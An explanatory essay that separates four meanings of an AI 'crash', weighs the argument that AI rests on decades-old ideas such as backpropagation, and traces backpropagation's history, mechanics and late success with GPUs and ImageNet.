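# Is AI a hype cycle that will crash? The argument from thirty-year-old ideas and the question of new ones

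## What "hype cycle", "AI winter", "slowdown" and "crash" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines for tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. It has gone by that name since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its reputation has risen and fallen several times since then. The current rise is by far the most expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI and describes companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure behind it.

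Many people expect the AI boom to end badly, and one of their arguments is that its ideas are old. Researchers already understood backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, by 1986. A few products used it in the 1990s, such as banks' cheque-reading machines, but mass use came only in the 2010s. On this view, the boom depends on research from a generation ago and will stall or crash once there is nothing more to gain from it. Critics answer that the age of the ideas matters much less than whether new ones keep arriving. It is hard to judge either side without knowing what would count as a crash, and people use that word and related terms for at least four different events.

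### Neural networks, training and scaling

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, which loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and sends a result to the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the network's output depends on these weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network has picked up patterns that nobody wrote into it. In a network for images, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones whole faces.

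A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text, mostly by having it predict the next word. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. Nearly all these models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its main device, "attention", calculates how much each word in a passage matters for interpreting the others. In "the dog chased the cat until it hid", attention lets the model connect "it" with the cat.

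Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the compute in the largest training runs has lately grown about fivefold a year. Scaling means improving AI systems by using more compute and data with largely the same methods. Ten times the compute brings a roughly predictable gain in performance, and this has held while models grew about a millionfold. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws, but they are observations without a theorem behind them, and they could fail at the next size up. They also describe scores on technical measures, not usefulness to a customer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discontinued even though its gains were in line with the scaling laws.

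Scaling strengthens the complaint about old ideas. If systems can improve for years without much invention, a run of impressive products doesn't prove that the ideas behind them are new.

### The hype cycle

The hype cycle is a claimed pattern in which expectations of a technology rise steeply, collapse, and then recover to a moderate level as the technology comes into use. It is usually shown as a chart that Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on technology, introduced in 1995.

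The line on the chart begins at the "Innovation Trigger", when a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking, often before anything usable exists. It climbs to the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", where, in Gartner's description, publicity has produced a number of success stories and often scores of failures. Trials then disappoint, the weaker suppliers go under, and the line drops into the "Trough of Disillusionment". On the "Slope of Enlightenment", later versions of the product work better and buyers learn what it is good for. The line levels off at the "Plateau of Productivity", where use becomes mainstream. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, the firm's analysts Linden and Fenn (2003) put adoption among the intended users at about 30 percent at the start of the plateau, and often well under 5 percent at the start of the Slope of Enlightenment.

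Gartner says on the page for its *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) that "the y-axis measures expectations". The 2003 version labelled the same axis "visibility". Neither measures what the technology can do. For that, Linden and Fenn point to a separate chart, the performance S-curve, on which ability rises slowly, then fast, then flattens. They say that most technologies follow the hype cycle because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology".

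Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe the chart as a bell-shaped curve of excitement combined with an S-shaped curve of technical maturity. The drop after the peak comes entirely from the excitement curve, and the maturity curve never turns down. So on Gartner's own model, somebody who says that AI is "in a hype cycle" has not predicted that the technology will stop improving. If anything, they have predicted that it will keep improving, since suppliers are supposed to be fixing their products throughout the trough.

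The chart is also less reliable for forecasting than its smooth line suggests. Analysts place each technology on it by consensus judgement, and researchers dispute how many technologies follow it. Its makers also allow for many exceptions. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says that some technologies enter the trough and never come out. Linden and Fenn gave AI as an example of a "phoenix" technology, one that repeatedly moves between enthusiasm and disappointment.

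Different branches of AI are at different points on the hype cycle. The same Gartner speaker placed generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) on the slide into the trough, and computer vision, an older branch, already on the plateau. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, at the peak. It reports that 17 percent of organisations had deployed them and more than 60 percent expected to within two years. Gartner (2026) also expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. If that happens, many companies will be disappointed, but the agents themselves could still be improving every month.

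Chatbots fit the curve less well than agents do. According to Linden and Fenn, the peak normally comes when almost nobody has adopted the product and it performs poorly. A technology with close to a billion users is well past that stage, regardless of its press coverage. The 2003 report mentions rare cases, such as instant messaging, in which adoption took off before or during the peak of hype, and chatbots may be another.

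### Winters, slowdowns and market crashes

"AI winter" is an older and looser term than "hype cycle". In a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the Yale researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the big government programmes fail, every startup goes under, "you can't get money for anything connected with AI", and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the AI winter.

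AIhub (2020), a website about AI research, published a conversation in March 2020 in which seven researchers discussed whether another AI winter was coming. Oskar von Stryk, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that "AI winter" could mean that overheated expectations cool down, that funding falls, or that progress is lacking. Steve Hanson, of Rutgers University, replied that people usually mean funding, and called a drying-up of government money "a serious bio-marker". Nobody discussed how these meanings differ, and the conversation moved on to whether deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was being oversold.

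Other writers define an AI winter differently. Fortune (2025) describes past winters as times when enthusiasm waned and investment dried up. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen define a winter as a period when funding, interest and progress all decline. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, gives the most exact definition. It requires annual global investment in AI to fall by at least half, so a loss of excitement alone does not count.

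Putting all three into one definition causes trouble, as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's findings illustrate. They converted sixteen published charts of AI's history to a common scale from hot to cold and found that the charts generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet the charts leave out a research boom between 2000 and 2010 in the Semantic Web, a project to make the contents of the web readable by machines, and in software agents that would use it. Whether that work amounted to much is debatable, but if a winter by definition requires progress to stop when funding does, calling the period a winter assumes that it didn't.

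Separate names make these events easier to tell apart. *Cooler expectations* means that people expect less from AI. An *AI winter* is a period of years in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. The standard examples are the slumps that historians usually date to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. A *slowdown* is a fall in the rate at which AI systems gain abilities, whatever happens to funding. A *market crash* is a steep fall in the share prices of AI companies and in investment in them, whatever happens to the technology. Von Stryk's list did not include a market crash.

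The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed scenarios for AI up to 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Two of them are useful references for a slowdown. In one, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did when it levelled off at about 500 knots after rising quickly from 1930 to 1960. Air travel still kept growing for decades after planes stopped getting faster. In the other scenario, progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s.

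### How each can happen without the others

Suppose that companies try AI agents, find half of the projects more trouble than they are worth, and managers start to roll their eyes at the subject. Subscriptions still bring in money, so laboratories keep their budgets. Investors never believed the wilder promises, so share prices hold, and the next models are better than the last. Expectations have cooled and nothing else has happened. Self-driving cars came close to this. The author of *The Prospect of an AI Winter* judged that public interest had clearly declined, yet companies in the field raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade. (The author admitted to not having found great data.)

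Suppose that governments run into debt and cut research grants in every field, while venture capital funds, short of cash for other reasons, stop backing AI startups. The public is as excited as ever. The large listed companies can pay for their research out of advertising profits, so their shares barely move, and their engineers build better models with the chips they already own. Measured by total funding, this is the start of an AI winter, though a newspaper reader might not notice it.

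A slowdown could happen on its own. Suppose three generations of models in a row each use ten times the compute of the one before but are hardly any better. The existing models are still good enough that hospitals and accountants spend those years fitting them into their work. Revenue climbs, investors are content, and research funding rises because everybody wants to get past the obstacle. People using AI for the first time are still impressed.

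A market crash could happen on its own if several companies offered equally good models and started a price war. Users would get more for their money, but profits would be far lower than shareholders had expected when they bought, and share prices might halve in a month. The companies would still have enough cash to start the next training run on schedule, and nobody outside finance would think any less of the technology.

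In practice, one of these events can cause another, most likely through money. Bengio and colleagues warn that if current investments fail to produce revenue, companies may cut back sharply on scaling, and the fivefold yearly growth in compute would then slow a great deal. A market crash could cause a slowdown in this way, and disappointing models could cause a crash by scaring off investors. Each of these links is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

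When people predict an AI "crash", they usually mean a market crash. For example, the prediction market question *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028* resolves to yes if three AI stocks fall at least 30 percent from their peak for three months running, or if venture funding and valuations shrink for two quarters in a row. In either case, three major financial news outlets must also use a phrase such as "AI crash" or "AI bubble burst". None of these criteria concern what AI systems can do. One betting question is weak evidence of how people generally use the word, but it matches ordinary usage in the financial press, where "crash" refers to a fall in prices.

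The argument from old ideas is about a slowdown, which is the most direct result if the stock of ideas runs out. The OECD's scenario of stalled progress could be caused by diminishing returns from larger training runs, trouble getting compute or other inputs, a significant drop in investment, or a lack of major breakthroughs in method. Only the last is a shortage of new ideas, which is not quite the same as the existing ideas being old.

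Predicting a slowdown from the age of AI's core ideas would require that ideas lose their capacity for further gains as they get older, and that new ones arrive too slowly to make up for it. Predicting cooler expectations, an AI winter or a market crash would also require a dependable link between slower technical progress and what the public believes, what funders spend or what shareholders will pay.

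## The argument from old ideas, premise by premise

James Somers, a writer and programmer, gave the clearest statement of this argument in *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He reasoned that AI today is deep learning, that deep learning is backpropagation, and that backpropagation was already more than thirty years old. Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had shown in 1986 that it could train a network with many layers, but computers weren't fast enough for Hinton and two of his students to beat the best image-recognition systems with it until 2012. Somers wrote that a visitor to Toronto's new AI institute would think something was just beginning, but that the revolution might be near its end.

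Somers asked whether researchers had "wrung nearly all we can out of backprop", and said that if they had, progress might plateau. His evidence was mostly a list of neural networks' weaknesses at the time. One system captioned a photo of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Changing a single pixel could fool an image recogniser. A network might need 40 million pictures to learn what a hot dog looks like, when a two-year-old needs one. Hinton himself complained that most conferences consisted of minor variations on existing work, when people should have been asking what was wrong with it.

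Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, said similar things for a different reason, which was to deflate predictions that AI would soon overtake people. In an essay on mistaken forecasts, Brooks (2017) wrote that the success of deep learning had been "thirty years in the making", that nobody had seen it coming, and that it was "an isolated event". He concluded that people were wrong to expect regular jumps of the same size. In a lecture at Oxford the following year, Brooks (2018) said that current AI was exploiting one algorithm, about nine years old, and that revolutionary concepts arrive fairly slowly, not every three weeks.

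The cycle described in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) is one of criticism, which peaked around 1958, 1988 and 2018. Each time, early successes led to grand claims, the work ran into unexpected difficulties, and philosophers and psychologists attacked. The successes of the first round included Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and the perceptron, an early neural network. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the main critic. The second round was about the neural networks of the 1980s, and the third is about deep learning. According to Chauvet, "a form of 'AI Winter'" generally follows.

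But Chauvet's thirty years are the gap between one quarrel and the next, so the paper doesn't support the claim that new techniques need three decades to reach the public. The evidence for a thirty-year cycle of quarrels is also weak, because three peaks give only two intervals and the first date is uncertain. By Chauvet's account, Dreyfus began his campaign in the early 1960s, and the book that did most to kill off the perceptron, by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, came out in 1969. If the first round of criticism peaked in the 1960s, the gap before the next was closer to twenty or twenty-five years.

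### The five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from old ideas to a crash. Assembled from their remarks, with the gaps filled in, it runs like this:

1. The core techniques of today's AI are decades old.
2. They took about thirty years to reach everyday use.
3. Newer ideas will take about as long.
4. The gains from the old ideas are nearly used up.
5. Investors have put in their money on the assumption that the gains will continue.

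So progress will stall, and once investors notice, the market will crash.

Somers states the first two premises and raises the fourth as a question. Brooks states the first and comes close to stating the third. Chauvet states none of the five. Nobody states the premise about investors, which the argument needs to get from a stall to a crash.

**The age of the ideas** depends on which part of the technology one dates, so estimates that differ by decades can all be right. Brooks said deep learning was nine years old in the Oxford lecture and thirty years old in the 2017 essay. More recently, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks called it "sixty years in the research making", with today's language models as the latest step. A writer for the commentary site Mind Matters (2019) put the underlying ideas at more than seventy years old, counting from a mathematical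 model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943.

Somers's reasoning obscures the fact that deep learning depends on backpropagation but is much more than backpropagation. Cars depend on the wheel, but the wheel's age doesn't mean that carmakers have run out of improvements. The transformer, which is trained with backpropagation, came out in the same year as Somers's article.

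A technique's age is also at most a hint that the gains from it are running out. Researchers could exhaust one within a year of its invention, or still be getting a lot out of it after a century.

**The thirty-year wait** is less certain than it looks. Somers's 26 years measure one technique between two chosen dates, ending in 2012 with a research result on recognising images rather than with everyday use. The wait is longer if counted to mass use, and much shorter if counted to the first working products, such as the cheque-reading machines of the 1990s.

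**The premise that newer ideas will take as long** is therefore a forecast from a single case. Brooks's own reasoning counts against it. He objected to the enthusiasts that no physical process drives AI innovation the way shrinking components drove computer chips, so no "law" determines how often major advances come. If he is right, no law sets the next wait at thirty years either. In the later essay, he says a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, though some take much longer.

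I think the argument's main flaw is that it confuses how long each idea takes with how often a big one arrives. Brooks's claim that revolutionary concepts come slowly is about how often they arrive, while the thirty-year story of backpropagation is about how long one idea took. Progress would stall only if big ideas were rare, and they can arrive often even if each one takes a long time.

The premise that **the gains from old ideas are nearly used up** matters most, and Somers was most tentative about it. The errors he listed showed that the systems of 2017 were poor at many things, but a poor system may have plenty of room to improve. Evidence that researchers were putting in more and more effort for smaller and smaller gains would have supported the premise better, but he didn't offer any. His own account of backpropagation also weakens his worry that the latest progress was "less science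 than engineering, even tinkering", because he wrote that most of the big leaps in its development had been technical improvements that took years of mathematics and engineering.

Chauvet summarises a fuller list by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who named ten limits of deep learning in 2018. These included needing too much data, failing to tell cause from correlation, and struggling with open-ended inference. Marcus qualified most of the ten with "thus far", which Chauvet rightly reads as caution. Marcus didn't claim that deep learning could never overcome them. Networks trained with backpropagation have improved greatly since then.

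**What investors assume** appears in these writings only as background. Somers mentions the money pouring into Toronto and the office towers filling with startups, but draws no conclusion about either. Brooks comes closest to discussing investors' assumptions. In a table of dated predictions, he wrote that venture capitalists would realize, no earlier than 2021, that a good investment needed more than "X + Deep Learning". He admitted to being a little cynical, and said there would be no way to know when they had realized it.

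He also gives an example of growth stopping even though nobody had run out of ideas. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage that $400 would buy in an iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. At that rate, the 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPod on sale that year held 128. Once an iPod could store anybody's whole music collection, customers stopped wanting more. Investors who had bet on the doubling continuing would have lost money. So a crash can happen when the premise about investors holds and the other four do not.

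### The same delay, read the other way

A long delay between an idea and its use does not by itself produce a gap in progress. A distillery that ages its whisky for thirty years can still sell bottles every year, provided that it filled casks every year three decades ago. In the same way, if every idea in AI takes thirty years to become useful, the ideas of 1997 will be ready in 2027 and those of 1998 a year later. Progress would stall only if researchers had published very little of value after the 1980s. The argument depends on this unstated premise, and none of these writers defends it.

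Somers ends his article on the hopeful reading, advising anyone who wants to see the next big thing to look for people working on "ideas that don't really work yet", because backpropagation looked like that in the 1980s. His example is Eyal Dechter's doctoral thesis at MIT, which describes a program that learned a new subject by building up a library of reusable parts, rather as a programmer does. The program had no practical use yet. Dechter's supervisor, Joshua Tenenbaum, said that he took inspiration from the story of backpropagation and that his group's work might need "another couple decades". Hinton was working on "capsules", groups of artificial neurons modelled on columns of cells in the brain. They hadn't improved his networks much, but he was sure that the theory was right and called its failure to work a temporary annoyance.

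In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) made the same point by predicting that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would be something "someone is already working on", with papers already published. When a reader asked which papers, Brooks laughed and replied that researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year. Hundreds of other lines of work ran alongside deep learning during its thirty years of slow progress, he said, and nobody could have known in advance which one would take off.

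Chauvet's paper discusses AI winters at length, but it supports the same view. It concludes that researchers often make quiet theoretical advances during a winter, and that these advances, together with faster computers, contribute to the next round of successes.

This offers some comfort, but not a great deal. Backpropagation is famous because it succeeded, and most of the hundreds of lines of work that Brooks mentions presumably never will succeed. An idea that is thirty years early looks just like a wrong one until it works. Tenenbaum and Hinton may have been in the same position as backpropagation's inventors, or as the people nobody remembers. Brooks himself was ambivalent. In the same exchange of comments, he said that AI would need many approaches combined and that researchers might not have any of them yet. One long-delayed success makes it reasonable to think that others will follow,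 but it gives no idea of how many or when.

The stock of waiting ideas also has to be refilled. Kairinos (2020) argued in *Are We Approaching an AI Winter?*, a post on a company blog, that the success of deep learning had drawn researchers into finding new uses for it, so that fewer were looking for its successor. If research fell behind applications, he wrote, there was a risk of an AI winter, by which he meant a period with fewer and fewer advances (a slowdown, in the terms used here). He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on this. His pessimism is about the supply of new ideas and doesn't depend on how old deep learning is.

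These remarks come from a journalist, a roboticist, a few bloggers and one historical paper. Most were not replies to one another, so they don't amount to a dispute between two schools, and Somers and Brooks appear on both sides. The nearest thing to a formal debate is the AIhub conversation of 2020, which started from opposed articles by Michael Jordan and Steve Hanson. The articles disagreed about whether the AI revolution had arrived, not about the age of its ideas. The nearest thing to an argument with its reply is two short paragraphs in Brooks's 2017 essay, where he calls deep learning an isolated event and then allows that "backwaters of AI research" may suddenly produce more such events. He doesn't try to settle how often they will come.

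### Collapse or disappointment

The argument can have a strong or a weak conclusion, and people switch between the two. The strong conclusion is collapse, in which AI stops improving and investors pull out. The weak one is disappointment, in which AI keeps improving but the changes people expected within years take decades.

Hardly anyone quoted here argues that a collapse is coming. Somers suggested only a possible plateau and did not discuss share prices. The Mind Matters writer expected the hype to be followed by another AI winter and mentioned the age of the ideas alongside that prediction, but a technique's age is no reason to expect funders to abandon it.

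Brooks argues that AI will disappoint people in the short run, citing the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His main example is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The first satellites went up in 1978 to help the military place bombs precisely. GPS was first used operationally in the 1991 Gulf War, with promising results, but many in the military distrusted it through the 1990s, and the programme was nearly cancelled several times. It gained acceptance in the early 2000s. GPS now guides aircraft, helps synchronise the American electricity grid and tracks people's runs, and its designers planned for hardly any of these uses. Brooks thought that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and again in 2017, and were probably underestimating its long-term effect.

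The weak conclusion requires much less than the strong one. Slow adoption and an impatient public are enough, even if the old ideas can still produce progress. GPS disappointed people for years, though nobody had run out of ideas about satellites. On New Year's Day 2018, Brooks wrote that having ideas is easy, turning them into reality is hard, and deploying them at scale is harder still. If that's right, the argument from old ideas is wrong about where the bottleneck is.

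Disappointing results could still lead companies to cut AI funding. In the AIhub conversation, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University relayed this worry from a colleague in industry. A company's first success with deep learning tends to come in a field it knows well. Google's engineers had twenty years of experience with speech when they added deep learning to their existing software, and it worked immediately. When managers then ask for self-driving cars, the engineers have no experience or software to build on, and progress is far slower. The colleague doubted that corporate budgets would last long enough. Hanson added that the dramatic failure of one overhyped product could cause a backlash.

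Michael Littman, of Brown University, was less worried than he had been because AI was by then in use on a large scale, which he thought protected against the worst outcomes of a winter. That was well before chatbots had nearly as many users as they do now. Wide use protects the technology better than it protects shareholders, because people who find a tool useful will probably keep using it after a crash but may never pay enough for it to justify what investors spent.

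## Backpropagation: how it works and why it waited

The thirty-year wait in the argument from old ideas comes from the history of backpropagation. The procedure is simple enough to work through by hand on a very small network, and doing so makes it easier to see what the method needed before it could become useful.

### One round of training

Training repeats four steps: run the network on an example, measure the error, work out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjust the weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the version that made the method famous.

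In the forward pass, the network takes in an example as a row of numbers. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and puts the total through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The following layer does the same with these new numbers, and so on up to the output. The error is half the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, added up over all the output units. (The half is only there to make the later arithmetic tidier.)

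The backward pass computes each weight's gradient, the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It uses the chain rule from school calculus. If B changes three times as fast as A, and C changes twice as fast as B, then C changes six times as fast as A. The backward pass applies this rule one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the input. Each weight then changes by its gradient times a small number, the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the error.

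Take a network with one input, one middle unit and one output, so that there are two weights in sequence. To keep the sums easy, leave out the S-shaped curve. Suppose the input is 2, the first weight is 3, the second weight is 0.5, and the right answer is 5. The middle unit's value is 2 × 3 = 6, and the output is 6 × 0.5 = 3. That is too low by 2, so the error is ½ × (3 − 5)² = 2. The backward pass then goes as follows:

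- The error changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 5 = −2. Raising the output would lower the error.
- The output changes with the second weight at a rate of 6, the value coming into that weight. The second weight's gradient is −2 × 6 = −12.
- The output changes with the middle unit's value at a rate of 0.5, so the error changes with that value at a rate of −2 × 0.5 = −1.
- The middle unit's value changes with the first weight at a rate of 2, the input. The first weight's gradient is −1 × 2 = −2.

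With a learning rate of 0.01, the second weight rises by 0.12 and the first by 0.02. Running the network again shows the effect.

| | Before | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 3 | 3.02 |
| Second weight | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Output (right answer: 5) | 3 | 3.74 |
| Error | 2 | 0.79 |

A bigger step, with a learning rate of 0.1, would have raised the output to 10.88 and the error to about 17. The gradients are accurate only for small changes, so training takes many small steps.

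In larger networks, a unit that feeds several units in the next layer affects the error through each of them, and the procedure adds these effects together. With the S-shaped curve back in place, each step backwards also multiplies by the curve's slope, which later proved a serious problem in networks with many layers.

The networks of 1986 were tiny. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained one to tell whether a row of six on-off values was symmetrical, which took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows. Another learned facts about relatives in two family trees, one English and one Italian. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. One of its middle units came to encode which generation a person belonged to, though the input contained nothing about generations. Earlier learning rules could adjust only the units for which the experimenter supplied the right answers,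 so people had to design the middle layers by hand.

### Why the backward pass is cheap

A more obvious way to find a gradient is to change one weight slightly and run the network again. If the first weight in the example goes from 3 to 3.01, the error falls from 2 to about 1.98, which gives a gradient of roughly −2, as before. But this takes an extra run for every weight, which backpropagation avoids by reusing its intermediate results. In the example, it worked out the −2 at the output once and used it for both weights.

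Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) report in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that computing all the gradients always takes less than six times the computation needed for the output, and typically two to three times, however many weights there are. They also timed both methods on a formula from chemistry with 50 variables. Changing the variables one at a time took about 29 times as long as computing the formula once, while the backward method took about twice as long.

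Backpropagation's advantage grows with the size of the network. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train. If its makers had found the gradients by changing one weight at a time, each update would have needed about 60 million runs of the network, rather than the equivalent of two or three. By a rough calculation, training on the same chips would have taken 300,000 years.

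Backpropagation saves time but uses more memory. The backward pass needs the values from the forward pass in reverse order, so the computer has to store or recompute them. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that this was a big concern when computers had very little memory, and that recomputing some of the values can cut the storage by orders of magnitude.

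The computation backpropagation needs, relative to running the network, doesn't rise as the network grows, so the procedure itself sets no obvious limit on size. This matters for the claim that backpropagation is nearly used up.

### Who found it, and when

The 1986 paper made backpropagation popular, but many people had independently invented the method earlier. Hinton, a co-author of the paper, confirmed this in an interview cited in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

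The mathematics of backpropagation came first from control theory, the study of how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, to a goal as efficiently as possible. Working out how an early movement of the controls affects the aircraft's final position is much the same problem as working out how an early layer of a network affects its output. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces the repeated use of the chain rule in control problems to papers by Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, and to a 1969 book by Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho, none of which dealt with training neural networks.

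People who were training neural networks in the 1960s missed backpropagation. In *Backstory of Backpropagation*, an essay that collects their recollections, Bernard Widrow of Stanford says his group would have "given our eye teeth" for such a method. But his units could only be fully on or fully off. A small change in a weight usually has no effect on such a unit, so the gradient is zero and there is nothing to send backwards. Replacing the sharp step with a smooth curve would have solved this, and the essay says it is still a puzzle why none of the pioneers tried that.

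In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described the efficient general procedure in his master's thesis. Computers round off the results of calculations, and he wanted to know how much each rounding affected the final answer. This is mathematically the same question as how much each weight affects the error. According to Griewank, the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He published some of the results in English only in 1976, and didn't present them as an efficient way to compute gradients. Few people took notice until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

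Paul Werbos discussed using backpropagation in neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis. According to the essay, he had worked out the method in 1971 and had trouble publishing it until about 1982. Schmidhuber identifies a 1981 paper by Werbos as the first efficient application of the method to neural networks.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, knew nothing of this when he worked out the method again in 1982. Hinton at first told him it wouldn't work, partly because training would get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that any small change makes worse even though much better ones exist elsewhere. Hinton spent the next couple of years on a rival method, which turned out to be extremely slow. When he went back to backpropagation and asked his students to program it, none volunteered, because they thought it was unrealistic as a model of the brain.

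The 1986 paper addressed the worry about local minima with experiments. It reported that its networks very rarely got stuck in a bad one, and that adding a few more connections usually provided a way around it. It also credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently finding variants of the method.

### Ten years, thirty or fifty

Backpropagation reached products sooner than the thirty-year story implies. From 1989, Le Cun and others applied it to convolutional networks, which need far fewer weights because they use the same small set to detect a feature anywhere in an image. By the mid-1990s, banks were using his networks to read cheques. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, described a system that read millions of cheques a month. Soon afterwards, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues,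 1998) put the figure at several million a day. At one point the technology read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

The breakthrough with ordinary photographs came in 2012, at an annual contest using a collection of labelled pictures called ImageNet. A program had five guesses at what each photo showed, out of 1,000 categories, and failed if none was right. The winner, AlexNet, failed on 15.3 percent of photos and the runner-up on 26.2 percent, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new introduction. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were also trained on pictures from outside the contest.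 A single network trained only on the contest's pictures failed on about 18 percent.

Within months, Google bought the small company that Hinton and his two students had formed, for $44 million. By 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all using such networks widely. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and made the technology familiar to almost everybody.

The table gives the wait in years between each pair of dates.

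| Counting from | Cheque readers, about 1995 | AlexNet, 2012 | Wide use by large companies, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson and Ho's book, 1969 | 26 | 43 | 48 | 53 |
| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | 25 | 42 | 47 | 52 |
| Werbos's thesis, 1974 | 21 | 38 | 43 | 48 |
| Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | 9 | 26 | 31 | 36 |

"About thirty years" counts from when backpropagation became famous to when it came to dominate the recognition of photographs or spread through the big technology companies. Other start and end dates are also reasonable. The invention lag, the time from a technique's first publication to the first product that depends on it and works well, is 21 years if Werbos counts as first and 25 if Linnainmaa does. The lag is nine years if we count from the paper that neural network researchers actually read.

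AlexNet came 42 years after Linnainmaa's thesis. For the first 16 of those years, hardly anybody who could have used backpropagation had heard of it. It then took about nine years to produce a working commercial product, a network that could read cheques. Another 17 years passed before AlexNet could recognise a leopard, and backpropagation changed very little in that time.

### What was missing

**Computing power** is the simplest part of the explanation. LeCun's 1998 document reader had 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. The two had similar designs, and Understanding AI concludes that AlexNet "was simply far larger". No chip in the early 1990s could have trained a network of AlexNet's size.

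The chips that eventually did so were made for video games. A graphics chip uses hundreds of small processors to draw many parts of the screen at once, and backpropagation can easily be split up in the same way. In 2006 Nvidia, which makes these chips, released software called CUDA that let programmers use them for other work. Few people wanted it, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's shares had lost about 70 percent of their value, though it was a terrible year for shares in general. In 2009 the company refused to give Hinton a free card, even after he told it that he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy them.

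Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards, which did the job hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have. On a processor only 200 times slower, their five-to-six-day run would have taken about three years, and researchers need many runs to find out what works. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to split the network across the two.

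**Labelled data** was just as scarce. A network with millions of weights can memorise a small set of pictures and then do badly on new ones. Until the late 2000s, the usual collections held tens of thousands of images. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, had built one with about 9,000 and in 2007 set out to make one with millions. She and a colleague calculated that her students would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut this to two years, with three people looking at each picture. Li released the result, ImageNet, in 2009, and it grew to 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories.

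This dataset can't be the whole explanation, although Krizhevsky and colleagues call it "the essential missing ingredient". ImageNet was available for the contests of 2010 and 2011, and both winners used support vector machines, a rival method that separates categories with a boundary placed as far as possible from the examples on either side. The 2011 winner barely improved on the one before, and Li began to wonder whether the critics of her project had been right. Accuracy rose sharply a year later, when Krizhevsky and colleagues used graphics chips to train a large neural network on the same pictures.

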